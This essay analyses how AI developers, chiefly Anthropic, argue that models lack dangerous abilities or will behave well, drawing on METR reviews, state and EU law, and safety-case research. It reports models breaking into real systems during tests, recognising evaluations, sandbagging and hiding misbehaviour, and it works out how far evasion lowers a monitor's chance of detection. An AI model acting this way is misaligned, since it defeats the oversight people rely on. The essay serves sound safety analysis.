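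These are plausible reasons why a model would fail at a long project, but they are not fixed limits. Anthropic found that better prompting and software reduced some of the weaknesses, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Most of the human testing also used an earlier version of the model with its refusal training removed, which may have had more pronounced weaknesses. If so, the tests understated the model's ability, which could lead a developer to wrongly rule out a dangerous ability. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

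The company also applied the wider biology safeguards it had introduced with the previous generation to Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the model. These safeguards restrict some legitimate research, but they should prevent some of the harm if the judgement about CB-2 is wrong. The risk is greater for Mythos 5.1 itself, which has looser safeguards, though only vetted users can access it.

The same pattern recurred with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The company again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes passages from the model's system card. In these passages, graders estimated that participants would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude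 Opus 5.5. But no plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision, but wants to know what score would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because reviewers of a negative capability claim need to know in advance which result would refute it. Otherwise, the developer can explain away each small improvement. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, since someone might find a way around the model's weaknesses.

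### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI could dramatically accelerate progress, which the company measures against a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve.

Anthropic's main evidence on whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers was that staff had used the model extensively and didn't find it close to replacing them. The company had stopped running many of its older research tests because recent models beat the best human scores. In a newer test, CoBench, a model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score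 at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 did not. The CoBench result is better evidence of inability than the biology scores, because Anthropic said beforehand what score to expect from a model with the ability.

METR has repeatedly checked such claims. In a review of the February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the published evidence inadequate. The report drew on a staff survey that was too small and loosely worded to be very informative, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

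In June, METR could not find an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with its own tasks. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. The model did very well at a programming contest with a clear numerical goal, but was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR judged, as it had for Mythos 5, that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. Part of METR's confidence about the upper bound came from a source it could not disclose, so outsiders can't check that part.

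METR (2026) then found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the previous generation at tasks where success is easy to verify. METR was uncertain, but thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. As these models improve, the remaining negative claims depend more on "judgement" and "taste", which are the hardest skills to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities are getting harder to measure.

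Acceleration could also cross the threshold without full replacement, and the evidence puts it much closer to doing so. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in which METR reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

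As a rough calculation, if the pace doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Applying the same share to METR's range gives about 1.1 to 2.5. The central figure is only slightly below the company's threshold of 2, and the range includes 2. The estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and AI may be speeding up messier work less.

Anthropic's private estimate was also close to the threshold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version of the August Risk Report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but omitted Anthropic's uncertainty.

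METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible, because a warning threshold should come before serious danger. But readers can't examine most of the reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster.

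Under the rule that applied to Claude Opus 4, a model needed stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that it was far enough below the threshold. A factor somewhere between 1.1 and 2.5 would not have met that test. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, the current threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds, so the company now has to establish danger rather than safety. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz objects to that decision, though he accepts the one about biology. He has the stronger case, at least if the threshold is supposed to give early warning, because a company with such an uncertain measurement will probably find out late if it waits for proof that it has passed 2.

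### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle the same doubt

OpenAI has also used a precautionary rule. When it launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it treated the product as "High" in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Both ratings were decisions about safeguards, not findings about ability, so lowering such a rating later does not necessarily mean that the model has become less able.

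Google DeepMind divides the range of scores into three parts instead of two. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company sets an alert threshold below each level. When a model reaches this threshold, the company tests it more closely and prepares safeguards, but doesn't yet treat it as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

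An alert threshold is a safety margin with set actions for the developer to take when a model crosses it, before the evidence is conclusive. This is less burdensome than applying full safeguards to every model whose abilities are in doubt. It works only if models cross the threshold long enough before the critical level for the developer to respond, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt anyone can guarantee that. The developer also still has to show that a model above the alert threshold is below the critical level, which is hardest to show in that range.

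### What the law requires

Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Their requirements differ in how much detail they include about proving that a model lacks an ability.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the most specific. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of risk in advance, based partly on what a model can do, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. That judgement must include a safety margin for under-elicitation, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. Testers must use elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do, and reduce the chance that the model is sandbagging. Together, these rules require most of a full negative capability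 claim. They put the burden on the developer but set no success rate, confidence level or size of margin, so two companies could follow the Code and reach different conclusions from the same results.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, is mainly about disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic ability. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law sets no minimum standard for elicitation or minimum size for the margin, and it doesn't require safeguards whenever tests are inconclusive. A developer can choose the weaker burden of proof, provided it says so. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives a company a reason not to write "cannot" when its evidence supports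 only "probably cannot".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further and would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's, so it too relies on developers describing and following their own methods. Neither state specifies how confident a developer must be before saying an ability is absent.

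### Do the published tests support the conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that developers seldom explain why their results imply safety. His clearest example is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported four biology tests, and o3 did well on one that the company called nearly saturated and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, but didn't say what score would have put it above. Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies' elicitation was too weak, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. OpenAI judged its open model, gpt-oss, by comparison with o3, so the doubt about o3 applies to gpt-oss too.

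A company could reply that publishing a detailed account of where a model fails at making a weapon would show attackers which parts they need to do themselves. A conclusion can also be right even when the public evidence for it is thin, as METR found with Opus 4.6. But that case supports Stein-Perlman too, since METR needed evidence from outside the report to reach the same conclusion. Letting independent reviewers see the private evidence is a better answer than asking for trust, and Anthropic has done this. In its recent system cards, Anthropic also explains much more about why a model falls short, but it still doesn't say how much better a model would have to do on the biology exercises to reach CB-2.

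Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is doubtful for a different reason. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025), he expects that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies won't know in time how to make a high-assurance case, which would have to show, in a way others could audit, that the chance of catastrophe was very low. He also expects that they won't stop for long enough to learn while competitors carry on. Work that helps only if a company waits for rigorous proof might therefore achieve little.

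Anthropic's later experience partly supports Greenblatt. Well before its models reached the level he had in mind, the company had trouble showing that they were below its thresholds, and it gave up the idea that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. One reply is that a safety case can be useful without giving high assurance, because writing it down lets reviewers find the weak steps, as they did with DeepMind's. Another is that a company's willingness to wait could change. Much of the disadvantage of delaying a model comes from competitors who don't delay theirs, so a law that required the same proof from every company would reduce that disadvantage.

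## Can observed good behaviour carry the argument instead?

A developer that can't show its model lacks a dangerous ability can instead argue that the model won't use it. Clymer and colleagues call this a trustworthiness argument, and they expected developers to need it once models became capable enough.

There are good reasons to expect that observed good behaviour can carry the argument. The skills that make a model dangerous are largely the ones customers pay for, so a developer that insists on inability gives up much of the product. Hospitals already rely on good behaviour in people who could do harm. An anaesthetist has the knowledge to kill a patient and needs it to do the job, so hospitals depend on training, references and a long record of safe work.

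A record of real use also covers tasks that no tester thought of, and it can be very large. By the rule of three, 300 million independent tasks without harm would put the harm rate below one in 100 million. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident.

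A trained disposition can also hold where a barrier fails, because it goes wherever the weights go. If a test environment turns out to be connected to the internet, a model that stops when it notices a real target does no further damage. AISI tested how Claude Mythos 5 behaves in a similar situation by giving it a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A disposition that fails in about a fifth of runs is a weak last defence, although a hacking test without safeguards is a hard setting.

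### What a clean record supports

A clean record limits the future harm rate only if future tasks resemble past ones. Suppose an office agent completes a million tasks without doing harm, but only ten of them gave it any reason to misbehave, such as a chance to hide a mistake by deleting a log. Over all tasks, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is about 3 in a million. Over the tempting ones, it is the limit for ten trials, which is 26%. If the company then lets the agent approve payments, and one task in 100 becomes tempting, the record is compatible with a harm rate of 0.26%, more than 800 times the first figure. Assuming the agent does harm only when tempted,

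future harm rate = share of future tasks that are tempting × chance of harm on a tempting task

The record limits only the last term, and if it contained no tempting tasks it doesn't limit that either.

The model changes as well as the tasks, and because a new model has no record of its own, developers rely on those of its predecessors. METR thought the changes in scale and training between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were plausibly large enough that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic used the good record of Opus 4.6 and earlier models to argue that Claude Mythos Preview would probably behave well too. But this was a bigger step, and because the new model was so much more capable, the company gave "less overall weight to this continuity argument" than before. The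 argument is therefore weakest just after a big jump in ability, when a developer most needs it.

Somebody also has to find the incidents. If a search finds a share d of them, a clean result on n tasks supports only

harm rate < 3 / (n × d)

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss incidents. The scan that found the first three break-ins left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. That set included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 carried out in January 2026. Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. So when METR was reassured in March by the absence of major incidents, an early version of the same model had already entered a real system, though during a test and not in the public use METR was describing.

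Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. This search was far more thorough, but it could only find misbehaviour that leaves traces. If a model hides its traces, d could be close to zero however many transcripts the company reads. An argument from a clean record therefore depends on a negative capability claim, namely that the model cannot misbehave without leaving evidence.

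### Models that recognise tests

Developers add to the record of observed behaviour by tempting the model to misbehave in staged scenarios and watching what it does. The results carry over to real use only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to classify records of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

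Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 to follow rules against deception, and its rate of covert misbehaviour in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert misbehaviour fell when the researchers increased this awareness and rose when they reduced it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising tests.

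In 2025, Anthropic researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and suppressed them while the model ran. The model sometimes behaved worse, but still as well as many earlier models or better. This is mildly reassuring, since much of the good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test. But suppressing a few patterns may not remove all of a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

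Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves in real use. In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it classifies the situation as real. If it classifies 98.9% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, about the rates that Williams and colleagues found for GPT-5.2, its misbehaviour rate in real use is 94.6/1.1, or 86, times its rate in tests. Nobody has shown that a current model behaves this way, but a low rate in tests doesn't rule it out.

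METR's main objection to Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 was that it relied on artificial scenarios without a close study of how far the model recognised them as artificial, and that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR also complained that Anthropic never said roughly how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

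### The eight claims in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines claims about ability, propensity and safeguards in one argument. Its section on misalignment covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The section lists eight pathways, from holding back effort on safety research to undermining decisions in major governments. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use.

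Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would affect a wide range of inputs, and "context-dependent" if it appears so narrowly that training and testing could miss it. For each kind, the risk is

P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The eight claims are mostly arguments that one of these terms is small. The last column of the table shows what follows for each if the first claim is false.

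| Claim | Main evidence | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | Poor results at reasoning secretly and disguising actions | – |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known cases look like overeager work on a task | Weaker |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Earlier models, training experiments, alignment tests | Mostly fails |
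| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar but weaker evidence, and the many steps a model would have to get right | Mostly fails |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring would catch repeated attempts | Only barriers that don't rely on detection remain |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent one from pervasive misalignment | Similar evidence, held with less confidence | Fails |
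| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Anthropic's own analysis of the pathways | The list stands, but not the assurance that monitoring covers it |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Sabotage is hard to hide, and few people have a motive | The point about motive stands |

Claim 1 is a negative capability claim. "Covert abilities" is Anthropic's term for the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit the harm they do. The claims about propensity depend on Claim 1 because they treat an absence of observed scheming as evidence that there is none.

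The incidents of 2026 are the best support for Claim 1 from outside the company. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the models left plenty of evidence in their reasoning and in logs, and concludes that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment. In one OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. These incidents are a biased sample, because an incident that left no evidence could not be among them.

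Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that Claim 1 is probably true for now but distrusts the evidence for it, which comes from tests that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise. He also points to the company's disclosure that training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading. That is a problem for Claim 1 because a model may learn to leave things out of its written reasoning if that reasoning affects its grade.

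METR had a similar doubt about the case for Opus 4.6, which made four main claims. It agreed with three of them but was uncertain about Claim 1, which said the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic had found the model significantly better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to, and METR expected that further training could bring out more of this ability. The evidence on concealment was gathered without such training. Claim 1 therefore has the usual weaknesses of an inability argument, including weak elicitation, possible sandbagging and a conclusion that soon goes out of date.

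### What is left if models can hide misbehaviour

As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 3 shows why. One of its four supports is that earlier, similarly trained models showed no severe pervasive misalignment, which is informative only if Anthropic would have seen it. Another is that researchers who deliberately trained misaligned models got conspicuous misbehaviour. If a model can hide, those experiments are weak evidence of what hidden misalignment would look like, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had already made Anthropic less confident in this support. A model able to conceal its behaviour could also undermine the other two supports, which are that misalignment is unlikely to appear in use without having appeared in training, and that the alignment assessment would have found it.

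Claim 5 depends on detection more directly. Anthropic reasons that a model would need many attempts to cause reversible harms, that many of those attempts would be monitored, that at least one would be caught, and that staff would then act. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of detection. Over 30 independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the model disguises its actions well enough to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 3%. The argument is also weaker for irreversible harms. A model that copies its weights to an outside computer needs to succeed only once, and Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could contain the damage afterwards.

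Claim 6 is hard to believe even if Claim 1 is roughly right. It concerns pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, and as Mowshowitz says, a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it never noticed. Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and relies mainly on Claim 3 to argue that such unnoticed misalignment is improbable.

Some of the assurance still holds because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals about itself. A limit on outgoing data still slows the theft of weights, an account without permission to make payments still can't make them, and most employees still have no motive to sabotage a model. The argument in Claim 4 that a model would need to get many steps right holds only in part, since a model that can hide its goals may also have hidden some of its skill.

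Proving Claim 1 would not be enough either. The threat model focuses on intentional harm and leaves out honest mistakes, but Mowshowitz regards most of the damage around the Hugging Face break-in as incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training. He also objects to Claim 7, arguing that dealing with eight listed dangers is weak evidence about unlisted ones because Anthropic prepared for the dangers on the list.

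### From "very low" to "low"

In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It still rated alignment risk "very low" when it assessed Claude Opus 5 shortly before the August report. In that report, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Taken at face value, the eight claims supported "very low" for the pathways they covered, but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

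None of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't contradict the claims, but they do show how a known fault can appear in a new setting. In its August account of the changes it was making, Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, but the models still ended up in other organisations' systems when their surroundings changed.

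The new rating was also provisional, because Anthropic published the report before reviewing the transcripts from AISI's test. Its assessment of them came out in October. An argument from behaviour needs this kind of revision, because each incident is evidence about propensity as well as a security problem to fix.

### Two safety cases for more capable models

An argument from propensity is stronger if it also explains why the good behaviour should continue. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what such an explanation might involve. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is able to sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system argues for an answer, another points out its flaws, and a judge decides who did better. The hope is that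 honest answers are easier to defend. The case needs four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest in use.
4. The work it does can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires that training explored enough strategies, so a model that avoids trying the best ones, which is called exploration hacking, would undermine it. The second depends on unfinished theory. For example, a dishonest debater might build an argument too complicated for anyone to find its flaw. For the third, the developer keeps training the agent while it works, which directly addresses the problem of changing conditions. The fourth limits where the case applies, since a mostly honest agent may be good enough for a thousand experiments that colleagues will check but not for a single irreversible action.

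*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reworks DeepMind's inability argument about Gemini for a customer. The customer is an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of the product code. The danger is that the agent schemes. RobotCorp can't retrain the agent or study its internals, so the new case adds a branch about how people check the agent's code. The new case also withdraws the justification for oversight inherited from DeepMind's case, so RobotCorp has to justify its own checks.

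The case also relies on being able to take the agent out of service. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing problems: the delay between detection and response, the growth of the agent's abilities while the claim is in force, and code in products that have already shipped. Switching off the agent does not fix a flaw in a robot already on a factory floor. Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the inability branch in later versions, which would make the case depend more on oversight.

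Each case relies on something the developer or customer making it can influence, rather than on the model's inability. A developer can train for honesty, as Buhl and colleagues propose, while a customer has to rely on checking the output. A customer could also include a safety case for the model in its own case, but AI developers don't currently provide such safety cases.

### Looking for danger instead of arguing for safety

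In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Her remedy is to make engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Arguments from good behaviour are especially prone to this bias because even a dangerous model gives millions of harmless answers that can easily be collected as evidence of safety.

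A company can guard against confirmation bias by having a team write the opposing case, as in the review of DeepMind's argument. Outside review can also help if the reviewers have enough access and independence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a review that the company can veto is a poor safeguard against the company's confirmation bias. METR expects different terms in future. The Risk Report also includes a review by Claude, which is useful for finding gaps but hardly independent.

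*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. It says these cases mostly argue that a system is safe because its developer found nothing wrong with it at deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. A safety case that leaves out this history can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. The paper connects this danger to the views of Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that writing safety cases has bad effects on how researchers think and believes developers should collect evidence instead.

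This objection applies to inability arguments as much as to arguments from behaviour, because both often begin with a finished model. Developers can partly answer it by including earlier steps in their argument, such as filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data or checking whether training rewarded deception. The answer is only partial because nobody can yet explain how a training run prevents scheming.

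Feakins and colleagues also criticise the proposal to read a risk case alongside the safety case. They point out that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them. The historical correction is fair, but it is a weak argument against reading both.

Barrett and colleagues offer a different defence against paper safety. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, revise it, and list what they don't understand. They have designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them. Such tests could reveal that a manager had signed an AI-written safety case without understanding it, though a manager who understands an argument can still be too ready to accept its conclusion.

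### When two weak arguments help each other

If neither inability nor good behaviour is convincing alone, a developer can use both. Suppose an inability argument and a propensity argument each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the system is safe as long as at least one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is deceiving its testers, and that this would make both arguments wrong. To keep each argument's total chance of failure at 10%, its chance of failing for some other reason has to be about 5.3% when there is no deception. The chance that both fail is then

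0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

The second argument cuts the risk from 10% to 5.3%, not to 1%. A third argument with the same weakness lowers it to about 5.0%, and adding more such arguments can't bring it below 5%.

The Risk Report has this weakness wherever several claims depend on Claim 1. More alignment tests, a longer record and better monitoring of written reasoning help against a model that misbehaves openly, but one that can hide its misbehaviour might defeat them all at once. A developer gains more from an argument that would fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a cable out of the building that carries only one megabit per second imposes the same limit on a model that has deceived every tester.
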